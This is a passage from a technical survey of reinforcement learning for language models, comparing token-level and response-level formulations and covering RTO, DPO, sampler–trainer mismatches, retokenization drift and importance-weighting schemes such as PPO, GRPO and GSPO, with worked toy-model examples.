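This saving comes from the extra scores, although Zhong and colleagues present it as an advantage of the token-level MDP over the response-level bandit. A learner that treats tokens as actions but receives only one score at the end still faces the same A^H possible responses. The token-level formulation can use token rewards, but someone still has to produce them.

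RTO gets them from a model trained with DPO, whose log-probabilities have a token-level interpretation as rewards. The argument rests on a property of training with a KL penalty. If π* is the best policy under a penalty of strength β, then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

where Q* is the value of choosing token a in state s. The right-hand side is the token's advantage under the best policy. Brown and colleagues use this relation to train token values directly, with the policy's own log-probabilities as part of the value function. Their method matched PPO on the training objective with 1-billion-parameter models, and a language-model judge preferred its outputs. Zhong and colleagues instead substitute the DPO-trained model for the unknown π* and give PPO the resulting number as a reward at each token. They keep the usual KL penalty and add the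 score from an ordinary reward model at the end.

They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and measured its win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both use a language model to judge the answers, and the figures below are corrected for length or style.

| Reward given to PPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score at the last token (ordinary PPO) | 19.47 | 16.2 |
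| RTO, at every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO's rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards moved to the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO's token rewards, with the total adjusted to equal the reward model's score | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO also matched PPO's final result with an eighth of the data. The most informative run is in the last row of the table. A response's total reward there was the same as under an ordinary reward model, and only the timing differed, yet nearly all of the improvement remained. At λ = 1, this change in timing doesn't affect the expected gradient, because it alters a token's return only by the rewards already given, which depend on the earlier text and so act as a baseline. The token rewards therefore seem to help by improving the advantage estimates, which is what the critic is meant to do. This fits the evidence that critics often do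 it badly.

### When the sampler has fewer actions than the trainer

The token-level MDP assumes that the model can choose any token in the vocabulary, but many sampling programs restrict the choice. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the trainer still computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, its action set differs from the sampling program's.

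Suppose the toy model samples with top-p at 0.9. After the first token b, the token a has a probability of 0.9, so the sampler always chooses it. Neither second token can earn a reward, so training should leave their probabilities unchanged. With full sampling and a response-level advantage of −0.3, it does so on average. Nine times in ten the sample is "ba", which changes the log-odds of a by 0.1 × −0.3 = −0.03, and one time in ten it is "bb", which changes them by −0.9 × −0.3 = +0.27. These changes average to zero. With truncated sampling, "bb" never occurs, so every sample changes the log-odds by −0.03. Training steadily makes a less likely and moves probability to b, the token that the sampler excluded.

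*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. In the first, the trainer saves the set of tokens the sampler kept at each position and sets the probability of all others to zero in its softmax. In the example, token *a* then has a probability of 1 in both programs, so its gradient is zero and the spurious push disappears. DeepSeek's sampling mask for its V3.2 model works this way. The second remedy, which is simpler and which *Stale but Stable* uses in its experiments, is to switch truncation off by setting top-p to 1, disabling top-k and sampling at a temperature of 1.

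*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) deliberately restricts the action set to make a large vocabulary easier to explore. Its algorithm, NLPO, lets the policy choose only from a top-p set of tokens, computed from a periodically refreshed copy of the policy. Restricting the action set is an error when the truncation applies only to sampling or only to the probabilities used in training, rather than to both.

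Checking the importance ratios before the first update can reveal this error. Both programs have the same weights at that point, so each token's ratio should be 1. Truncation makes the ratio equal to the total probability of the tokens the sampler kept, 0.9 in the example. Ordinary numerical differences between the programs scatter the ratios on both sides of 1, while truncation only lowers them. The check works only if the sampler records its probabilities after truncation, because with untruncated probabilities the ratios would stay near 1.

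### Tokens the model never chose

The other error arises when a pipeline stores responses as text. Different token sequences can spell the same string, but an encoder always converts a given string to the same tokens. Suppose the toy model's vocabulary had a third token, spelled "ab". The model samples a and then b, the program saves the string "ab", and the trainer's encoder turns it into the single token. The trainer then rewards an action that the model did not take and may have given a very low probability, while the sampled tokens a and b get no credit. Reading the saved responses would not reveal the error, because the text is correct.

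vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* traces the problem to common server interfaces that returned only strings. Agents are especially exposed, because their programs repeatedly convert a growing conversation to text and back. One changed token also affects everything after it. As *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a command line, explains, the trainer then computes the probability of every later token given a prefix the model never had.

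How often the tokens change depends on the cause. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) examined 8,564 places where a model's text met a tool's reply. Encoding the two pieces together instead of separately changed the tokens in only 19 of them. Each time, an equals sign at the end of the model's text merged with a full stop or minus sign at the start of the reply. Other steps in a pipeline can alter the text itself. In cases constructed for the paper, reapplying the template that formats a conversation changed the text in four of six, and rewriting a tool call in a standard format changed it in all nine. These counts don't measure how often such changes happen in practice.

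The remedy is to keep the sampled tokens and never re-encode them from text, as Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* recommends. LMSYS (2026) calls this "token-in, token-out", meaning that the trainer must evaluate exactly the sequence that the sampling program read and produced. *ProRL Agent* (2026) stores each token's ID and log-probability when it is sampled, and tokenizes only new material, such as a tool's reply. The same rule applies to VinePPO's saved prefixes, because a prefix restored from text may be a different state.

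A trainer that must work from text can re-encode a batch of responses and compare the new token IDs with the sampled ones. A difference in length is the clearest sign of a mismatch, because the recorded log-probabilities no longer line up with the tokens. If the lengths match, the replaced tokens tend to show up as isolated probability ratios far from 1.

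## Treating the whole response as one action

In the response-level formulation, the complete response y is the only action, and the episode ends with its score R(x, y). A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 responses of 100 tokens. REINFORCE can train on this action set without listing every response, because it only has to sample a response and compute its log-probability.

### Bandit learning in machine translation

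The formulation suits situations where feedback is scarce. Someone using a translation program may be willing to rate a translation but not to write a better one. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) designed a learner for this case in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler sees what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid.

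Their model gives each candidate translation a probability proportional to exp(w·φ(x, y)), where φ is a list of numerical features and w holds the weights. In each round the program receives a sentence, samples one translation ỹ, obtains a loss Δ(ỹ) between 0 and 1, and makes the update

$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\Delta(\tilde y)\big(\phi(x,\tilde y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_w}[\phi(x,y')]\big)$$

with learning rate α. The last bracket is the gradient of log p_w(ỹ|x), so this is REINFORCE with a loss in place of a reward.

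Sokolov and colleagues simulated the user by giving each translation a single score, computed against a reference that the learner never saw. The learner adapted a system trained on European Parliament proceedings to news commentary by reranking its best candidate translations. This raised the BLEU score from 0.2579 to 0.2705, which closed a little under half of the gap to a system trained on news translations (0.2854). Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended the method to neural networks, added variance reduction, and reported gains of up to 5.89 BLEU points (on the scale from 0 to 100), again with simulated feedback.

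Sokolov and colleagues distinguished their model from earlier applications of reinforcement learning to language, which had a sequence of states with an action and a reward at each. But "bandit" in this literature can also describe just the feedback, one score for the one output tried, which still allows a method to treat each word as an action. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) points out that such feedback rules out ordinary likelihood training because there are no reference translations to imitate.

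InstructGPT's training environment treated the whole response as one action, but its optimizer worked with tokens and prefixes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes a "bandit environment" that presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, scores it with a reward model and ends the episode. Labellers also judged whole responses, ranking between four and nine for the same prompt. The training algorithm, however, was PPO, with a KL penalty at every token and a value function that started as a copy of the reward model.

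### Why the expected gradient is the same

This mixture is consistent, because the two formulations have the same expected gradient under four conditions: the samples come from the current policy, the score arrives once at the end, there is no discounting, and the token advantages are exact. The proof is short. Let s_t be the prompt plus the text before token t, and write g_t for ∇log π_θ(y_t|s_t). The response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the response-level gradient with a baseline b is

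$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (R-b)\,g_t\Big]$$

Two facts turn this into the token-level gradient. First, each token's baseline may depend on the text before it without changing the average, so we can replace b with V(s_t), the value of the prefix. Second, once s_t and y_t are fixed, g_t is fixed too, and only R is still random. Its average is then Q(s_t, y_t), the expected reward after choosing that token, so R and Q give the same expectation when multiplied by g_t. Together,

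$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (R-b)\,g_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t)\big)\,g_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,y_t)\,g_t\Big]$$

The left-hand side treats the response as the action and the right-hand side treats each token as one.

The equality still holds when the reward includes a KL penalty. The penalties on earlier tokens depend only on s_t, so they drop out by the first fact, and Q includes the penalties on later ones. The penalty also depends on θ, but differentiating it only adds −β times the average of ∇log π_θ(y|x), which is zero.

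In the toy model, "ab" has a response-level advantage of 0.7, which the token-level account splits into 0.2 for the first token and 0.5 for the second. A single sample therefore credits the first token differently in the two accounts, but the averages agree. For the log-odds of a as the first token, the response-level average is

$$0.3(0.7)(0.4)+0.3(-0.3)(0.4)+0.4(-0.3)(-0.6)=0.12$$

where the terms come from "ab", "aa" and the two responses that begin with b. The token-level average is 0.6(0.2)(0.4) + 0.4(−0.3)(−0.6), which is also 0.12. The other two choices in the model agree as well:

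| Log-odds that training adjusts | Average gradient, both accounts | Variance, response-level | Variance, token-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a as the first token | 0.12 | 0.026 | 0.0024 |
| b after a | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| a after b | 0 | 0.0032 | 0 |

Token-level advantages reduce the variance about elevenfold in the first row but only 1.4-fold in the second. In the third row no response can earn a reward, so the weights never move under the token-level account, but they move back and forth around zero under the response-level account.

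These variances assume exact values. With an imperfect critic and λ below 1, the token-level gradient is biased, so the two averages can differ.

### The case against modelling partial responses

In early 2024, PPO with a value network was still the standard algorithm for training on human preferences. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) proposed treating the whole response as the action and dropping the value network. In place of PPO, they tested REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as its baseline, and RLOO with k responses to each prompt.

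Part of their argument is that the problem reduces to a bandit, because the reward model scores only complete responses and appending a token has a deterministic result. This justifies describing the whole response as one action, but token values can still be useful, since they reduce the variance in the toy model, which has the same structure.

The other part is empirical. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that earlier failures of REINFORCE on text came from networks with random or weak starting weights. A fine-tuned model concentrates its probability on few tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model they examined, the most probable token had about 60 per cent of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 had over 90 per cent. They expected gradients to be stable enough that reducing variance further would not justify adding any bias. In PPO, the reward fell steadily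 as they lowered λ from 1 to 0. Clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

The main experiments used Reddit posts from the TL;DR summarization dataset and dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset. GPT-4 compared each trained model's output with a reference response. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

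| Method | Action in the update | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | Response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with running average | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The closest comparison between treating each token as an action and treating the whole response as one action is between the vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE. The vanilla policy gradient gives each token the reward that follows it minus a learned baseline for the prefix. REINFORCE's win rate is higher by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, but these gaps could be chance, because a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 1,000 test prompts. The two methods should also have nearly the same expected gradient, so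 they differ more in their baselines than in their actions. The learned baseline, which predicts a value for every prefix, did no better than REINFORCE's single running average.

The large gaps have other causes. PPO and the vanilla policy gradient both treat tokens as actions, yet they are 20 points apart on HH with Llama. PPO's responses there averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the vanilla method and about 60 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone badly. RLOO and REINFORCE both treat the whole response as the action, and RLOO's lead probably comes from the better baseline that several samples provide.

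The experiments support the claim that modelling partial responses was unnecessary for these tasks, where responses were short and the reward was a learned preference score. They do not show this for tasks where value estimates for partial responses are accurate enough to help. VinePPO, which makes those estimates from fresh samples, later beat RLOO in every comparison on school and competition maths. Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not test rewards for partial responses.

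Most pipelines now follow the proposal in doing without a critic and comparing several responses to the same prompt, but GRPO, published in the same month, still computes a ratio for each token.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With responses as actions, we can write down the policy that training with a KL penalty is trying to reach. Fix a prompt, and let r(y) be the reward, π₀ the reference model and β > 0 the strength of the penalty. The objective is

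$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation, a known result that they build on. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

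$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique best policy, with score β log Z.

For the toy model at β = 1, the weight of "ab" is 0.3 × e = 0.815, and the weights of the other three responses still total 0.7. Z is therefore 1.515, and the probability of "ab" is 0.815 / 1.515 = 0.54.

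| Response | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| ab | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1 |
| ba | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| bb | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |

At β = 1, the fully trained model therefore still fails 46 per cent of the time. The objective is 0.30 before training and 0.42 at the optimum. For a model that always answers "ab", it is −0.20, because the penalty of 1.20 is larger than the reward of 1. The unrewarded responses keep their original proportions relative to one another, because the formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

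A trainer cannot usually compute π* this way, because Z is a sum over every possible response.

### DPO with responses as actions

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids computing Z. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, in which someone preferred response y_w to response y_l for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume that these preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

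$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The optimum above allows us to write each reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Both responses have the same prompt and therefore the same Z(x), which cancels in the difference. DPO then puts the model being trained, π_θ, in the place of π* and maximizes the probability of the recorded preferences. If r̂(y) stands for β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the loss for each pair is

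$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

DPO needs no separate reward model, because the model's implied reward, r̂, acts as one. It also samples no responses during training, and Rafailov and colleagues present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. If β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability, the substitution can represent any set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. It fixes the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

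The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. It is scaled by σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), which is larger the more wrong the model's current ranking is. Suppose people compare "ab" with "aa" in the toy model, with β = 1. The two responses' rewards differ by 1, so under Bradley–Terry people prefer "ab" 73 per cent of the time. At the optimum, the implied rewards also differ by 1. Each label for "ab" then has a factor of 0.27, and each label for "aa" has a factor of 0.73 in the opposite direction. These contributions cancel on average because 73 per cent of the labels are for "ab" and 27 per cent are for "aa".

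The balance depends on the labels disagreeing. If every label favours "ab", then for any β the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, so minimising it no longer gives the π* for a reward difference of 1.

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in about 61 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. Ahmadian and colleagues, using their own implementations on the same dataset, measured 66.6 for DPO and 67.6 for PPO, while RLOO beat both. The ranking of DPO and PPO evidently depends on implementation. Even a clear winner would be weak evidence about the choice of action, because DPO also differs from PPO in learning from fixed data.

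### DPO with tokens as actions

PPO treats tokens as actions, and DPO's original derivation does not. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out to remove this mismatch by deriving DPO again in the token-level MDP. Let r_t be the reward for token t, and let V*(s) be the highest expected return from state s once the KL penalty is included. The derivation starts from the relation that RTO also uses, in which a token's log-ratio under the best policy equals its advantage:

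$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

Adding this up over the response cancels every intermediate value, and the value after the end-of-sequence token is zero. What remains is

$$\sum_t r_t=V^*(x)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

V*(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two responses just as Z(x) did. For a terminal reward, it equals β log Z(x). The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the two derivations give the same loss. The same pairs therefore change the weights in the same way, so by the test used earlier, the derivations differ only in wording.

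The new derivation adds an interpretation of the individual token terms. In the toy model at β = 1, the optimum gives these log-ratios:

| Response | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | +0.20 | +0.38 | +0.58 |
| aa | +0.20 | −0.62 | −0.42 |
| ba | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| bb | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |

The sum for "ab" differs from each of the others by exactly 1, as its reward does. Within "aa", the good first token gets a positive number and the second a negative one, although the preferences were only about whole responses. These numbers differ from the plain token advantages of 0.2 and −0.5 because they refer to the best penalized policy, while the plain advantages refer to the policy before training.

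*From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) proved a similar link between the two levels before DPO. The proof works backwards from the last token to show that, when randomness earns a bonus, the best token-by-token policy matches a target distribution defined by the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the token interpretation on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on TL;DR. In one example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token log-ratios differed between the two summaries at both changes and were similar elsewhere. Two other examples showed the same pattern. Three hand-picked cases without a measured error rate are weak evidence, which Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge by calling for larger studies. The RTO experiments, in which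 PPO improved when it received such log-ratios as token rewards, are a better test of whether the log-ratios are useful.

They also tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of sampling one. In theory, searching for probable text under the best policy is the same as using a value function to search for high reward. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent on 256 test posts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which is consistent with the search exploiting errors in the learned reward. A PPO-trained model also improved with two beams and got worse with more, so the pattern is not specific to DPO.

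Their last result explains why the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training. For any policy π, the average implied reward of text from the reference model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is zero at the start and negative once the policy has changed, falling to −0.12 in the toy model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. This makes those responses typical of the reference model, so their probability should fall on average. Their probability did fall in the experiment, and without that first stage the implied rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. The explanation works equally well with whole responses as actions, as in the formula here, so it does not favour the token-level account.

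The second derivation needs more assumptions than the first. Preferences must follow Bradley–Terry on the sum of the token rewards. Both responses must start from the same prompt and reach an end-of-sequence token, which excludes responses that hit a length limit. The text must never return to an earlier state, because the proof that each reward function has exactly one matching set of token values works backwards from the end. Even with these assumptions, preferences do not determine the original token rewards. For example, a single reward of 1 at the end of "ab" leads to the same preferences and best policy as the log-ratios in the table.

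The environment must also be deterministic, adding each chosen token to the text and nothing unpredictable. If a user or a tool can reply unpredictably partway through, the expected value before the reply generally differs from the value after it, and the intermediate terms no longer cancel. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on complete trajectories could teach agents to explore, but their derivation covers that case only if the replies are deterministic.

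## Where the token and response accounts give different training

Token-level and response-level training have the same expected gradient only if the samples come from the current policy. Most pipelines break this condition by making several updates from one batch, because generating text is slow. In asynchronous training, where sampling and training run at the same time, one response can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

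A second difference comes from the two programs involved, the inference engine that samples text and the training engine that computes gradients. Their low-level code and sometimes their numerical precision differ, which is why they can disagree on a token's probability even with identical weights. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split a token's importance ratio into one factor for each cause:

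$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

μ_old is the distribution the inference engine sampled from, and π_old is the distribution the training engine computes from the same weights. The first factor is the sampler–trainer mismatch and the second is staleness. GRPO's original ratio contains only the second factor, so it does not correct for any mismatch between the engines.

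### Four ways to weight an old sample

The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* lists three errors that samples from an old policy cause when tokens are the actions. The old policy chose each action, and it reached the states with different frequencies than the current policy would. It also wrote the rest of each response, so the final reward reflects its later behaviour. When whole responses are the actions, only the first error exists, because the prompts come from a dataset and the score of a finished response doesn't depend on the policy.

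Trainers correct for old samples by multiplying each token's gradient by a weight. If ρ_t is the ratio of token t and T is the length of the response, the four candidates are

$$\underbrace{\rho_t}_{\text{token}}\qquad \underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{T}\rho_i}_{\text{response}}\qquad \underbrace{\prod_{i=1}^{t}\rho_i}_{\text{prefix}}\qquad \underbrace{\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{T}\rho_i\Big)^{1/T}}_{\text{GSPO}}$$

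PPO and GRPO use the token ratio. GSPO uses the geometric mean of all the token ratios in the response.

The toy model shows what each weight corrects. Suppose again that an update has raised the probability of a as the first token from 0.6 to 0.75 and lowered the probability of b after it from 0.5 to 0.45. The trainer still has samples from the old policy, in which "ab", the only rewarded response, has a probability of 0.30. With the plain reward, no baseline and no division by length, the average gradients are:

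| Weight | On the two tokens of "ab" | Log-odds of a as first token | Log-odds of b after a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | 1.25, 0.90 | 0.094 | 0.149 |
| Product over the response | 1.125, 1.125 | 0.084 | 0.186 |
| Product over the prefix | 1.25, 1.125 | 0.094 | 0.186 |
| GSPO | 1.06, 1.06 | 0.080 | 0.175 |
| Correct value | | 0.084 | 0.186 |

The token ratio gets both gradients wrong. The first token's gradient is too large because the old policy sampled the second token, and after "a" it succeeded 50 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the current policy. The second token's gradient is too small because the old policy reached the state "a" in 60 per cent of samples, compared with 75 per cent for the current policy. The prefix product fixes the second error but not the first. GSPO's weight makes both gradients about 6 per cent too small. With several rewarded responses,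 the size of this error would vary between them, so the direction of the update would change as well.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that the prefix product gives an unbiased gradient. The proof uses the exact advantage of each token, which depends only on the text up to that token. The paper's training algorithm, CTPO, instead uses GRPO's group-relative final reward, so it still has the error in the first gradient column.

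The product over the response is the only weight in the table that is correct when the only reward comes at the end, but its variance is high. In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate the variance, assuming the ratios are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The variance of a product of t ratios is e^(tσ²) − 1, which grows exponentially with t, while the variance of their geometric mean shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. The last column below applies their formulas to a response of 1,000 tokens with σ = 0.05.

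| Weight | What it corrects | Bias | Variance of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | The choice of the current token | Yes, from states and later tokens | 0.0025 |
| Product over the response | Everything | None | 11.2 |
| Product over the prefix | The current token and the state | None with exact advantages; some with a final reward | 0.0025 at the first token, 11.2 at the last |
| GSPO | Nothing exactly | Yes | 0.0000025 |

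Zhang and colleagues explain that the prefix product is less noisy than the full one because the ratios after token t average 1 whatever came before. Including them adds variance without correcting anything about token t. If the two policies are close, the variance of the full product is about T/t times that of the prefix product, so using the prefix product reduces variance most for early tokens.

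### A response of 1,000 tokens

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and a positive advantage, and updates have made every token 1 per cent more likely, so each token ratio is 1.01. The product of these ratios is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and their geometric mean is 1.01.

The standard PPO range allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. GSPO's published range is 0.9997 to 1.0004.

| Weight | Value | PPO's range clips | GSPO's range clips |
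|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | 1.01 at every token | Nothing | Every token |
| Product over the response | About 21,000 | The whole response | The whole response |
| Product over the prefix | From 1.01 to about 21,000 | Token 19 onwards | Every token |
| GSPO | 1.01 | Nothing | The whole response |

Standard PPO clipping on token ratios therefore has no effect here, although the response has become 21,000 times more likely. GSPO clips the whole response. Its upper limit of 1.0004 allows the probability of a 1,000-token response to rise by a factor of 1.0004^1000, or 1.49. The same limit allows a factor of 1.04 at 100 tokens and about 55 at 10,000, so it restricts the total change in a long response much less.

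If the advantage were negative, none of these combinations would clip anything, because clipping would then apply only to ratios that have fallen too far. The full product would multiply the negative advantage by 21,000. To prevent such extreme weights, Cai and colleagues also cap the ratio at 10 in all their runs.

The example is extreme because every ratio moves in the same direction. If the logarithms of the ratios instead varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the product over 1,000 tokens would lie between about 0.73 and 1.37 two-thirds of the time.

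### GSPO's argument and experiments

Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced GSPO in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) because large GRPO runs by Alibaba's Qwen team had collapsed, often irreversibly. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the clipping range did not help. They argue that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward, and that GRPO's token ratios add noise because each is based on a single sample from its next-token distribution.

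The single-sample objection is weaker than it sounds. An importance ratio is correct on average even with one sample per state, because the averaging is over the whole batch. A trainer also has only a few samples from the distribution over responses. The token ratio does leave the distribution of states and later tokens uncorrected, but GSPO's ratio doesn't correct these exactly either. Taking the T-th root keeps GSPO's ratio close to 1, so it mainly determines whether a response is used at all.

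The experiments used a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch of samples. GRPO's ratio was clipped outside the range 0.8 to 1.27, which Zheng and colleagues say they tuned carefully. At equal compute, GSPO had higher training reward and higher scores on AIME 2024 (competition maths), LiveCodeBench and CodeForces (both programming). The results are reported only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet learned more from the fewer tokens that remained. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. But the two methods differ in both the ratio they use and how strictly they clip, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

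The model is a *mixture-of-experts* network, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. After one update, about 10 per cent of the experts active for the same response had changed. When different experts compute a token's probability, that probability can jump, and its ratio with it. To converge on this model, GRPO needed Routing Replay, in which the trainer records which experts the old policy used and makes the current policy use the same ones when it computes the ratios. GSPO converged without it. Zheng and colleagues explain that a response's overall likelihood changes much less than those of its individual tokens. They also expect GSPO to tolerate numerical differences between engines better, which could make it unnecessary to recompute the old probabilities in the training engine.

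GSPO-token, a variant of GSPO, keeps the response-level ratio but lets each token have its own advantage. If all tokens in a response have the same advantage, GSPO-token has the same gradient as GSPO.

### The token objective as an approximation

The Qwen team's later paper, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, has the same first author but reaches a more favourable view of token ratios. Write each ratio as 1 + δ_t. If the δ_t are small,

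$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

The left side is the response-level ratio. Multiplying the right side by the reward and taking the gradient gives the token-level update, because the gradient of the constant 1 is zero. So, to first order, training with token ratios improves the response-level objective.

The approximation drops products such as δ₁δ₂, and a long response has many of them. In the example above, the approximation gives 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11, while the true product is about 21,000. If each ratio is instead at GSPO's upper limit of 1.0004, the approximation gives 1.40 and the true product is 1.49. The approximation is therefore accurate only when the change summed over the whole response is small, which keeping each token's ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee.

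Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether methods that keep the approximation accurate also keep training stable. Their baseline, MiniRL, sums the token gradients without dividing by length and weights each by the ratio between the training and inference engines' probabilities. It uses only the staleness factor to decide what to clip. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 maths problems and tested it on 90 competition problems, with 32 samples for each. They ran inference at 8-bit precision and training at 16-bit to create a large mismatch between sampler and trainer.

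With one update per batch, there is no staleness, so the ratio corrects only the mismatch between engines. Without this correction, training quickly collapsed and *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are, fell sharply. Dividing by response length left training stable but lowered performance. Routing Replay brought the two engines closer together but didn't improve results, perhaps because it trains the model with a fixed choice of experts that it might not make on its own.

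With two or more updates per batch, both clipping and Routing Replay became necessary. The better form of replay depended on how old the samples were. At two updates per batch, replaying the experts that the training engine had chosen for the old policy worked better. At four and eight, replaying the inference engine's choices worked better, and training with the other form eventually collapsed when the samples were very old.

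These experiments support token ratios when the policies stay close, but they don't show which method is better because they include no GSPO run. Zheng and colleagues left response-level clipping for later work.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) starts from a different objective, which rewards the new policy but penalizes it for moving away from the current one. As with the KL-penalized optimum derived earlier, the best policy π satisfies a condition for any two responses to the same prompt:

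$$r(y_1)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1)}=r(y_2)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2)}$$

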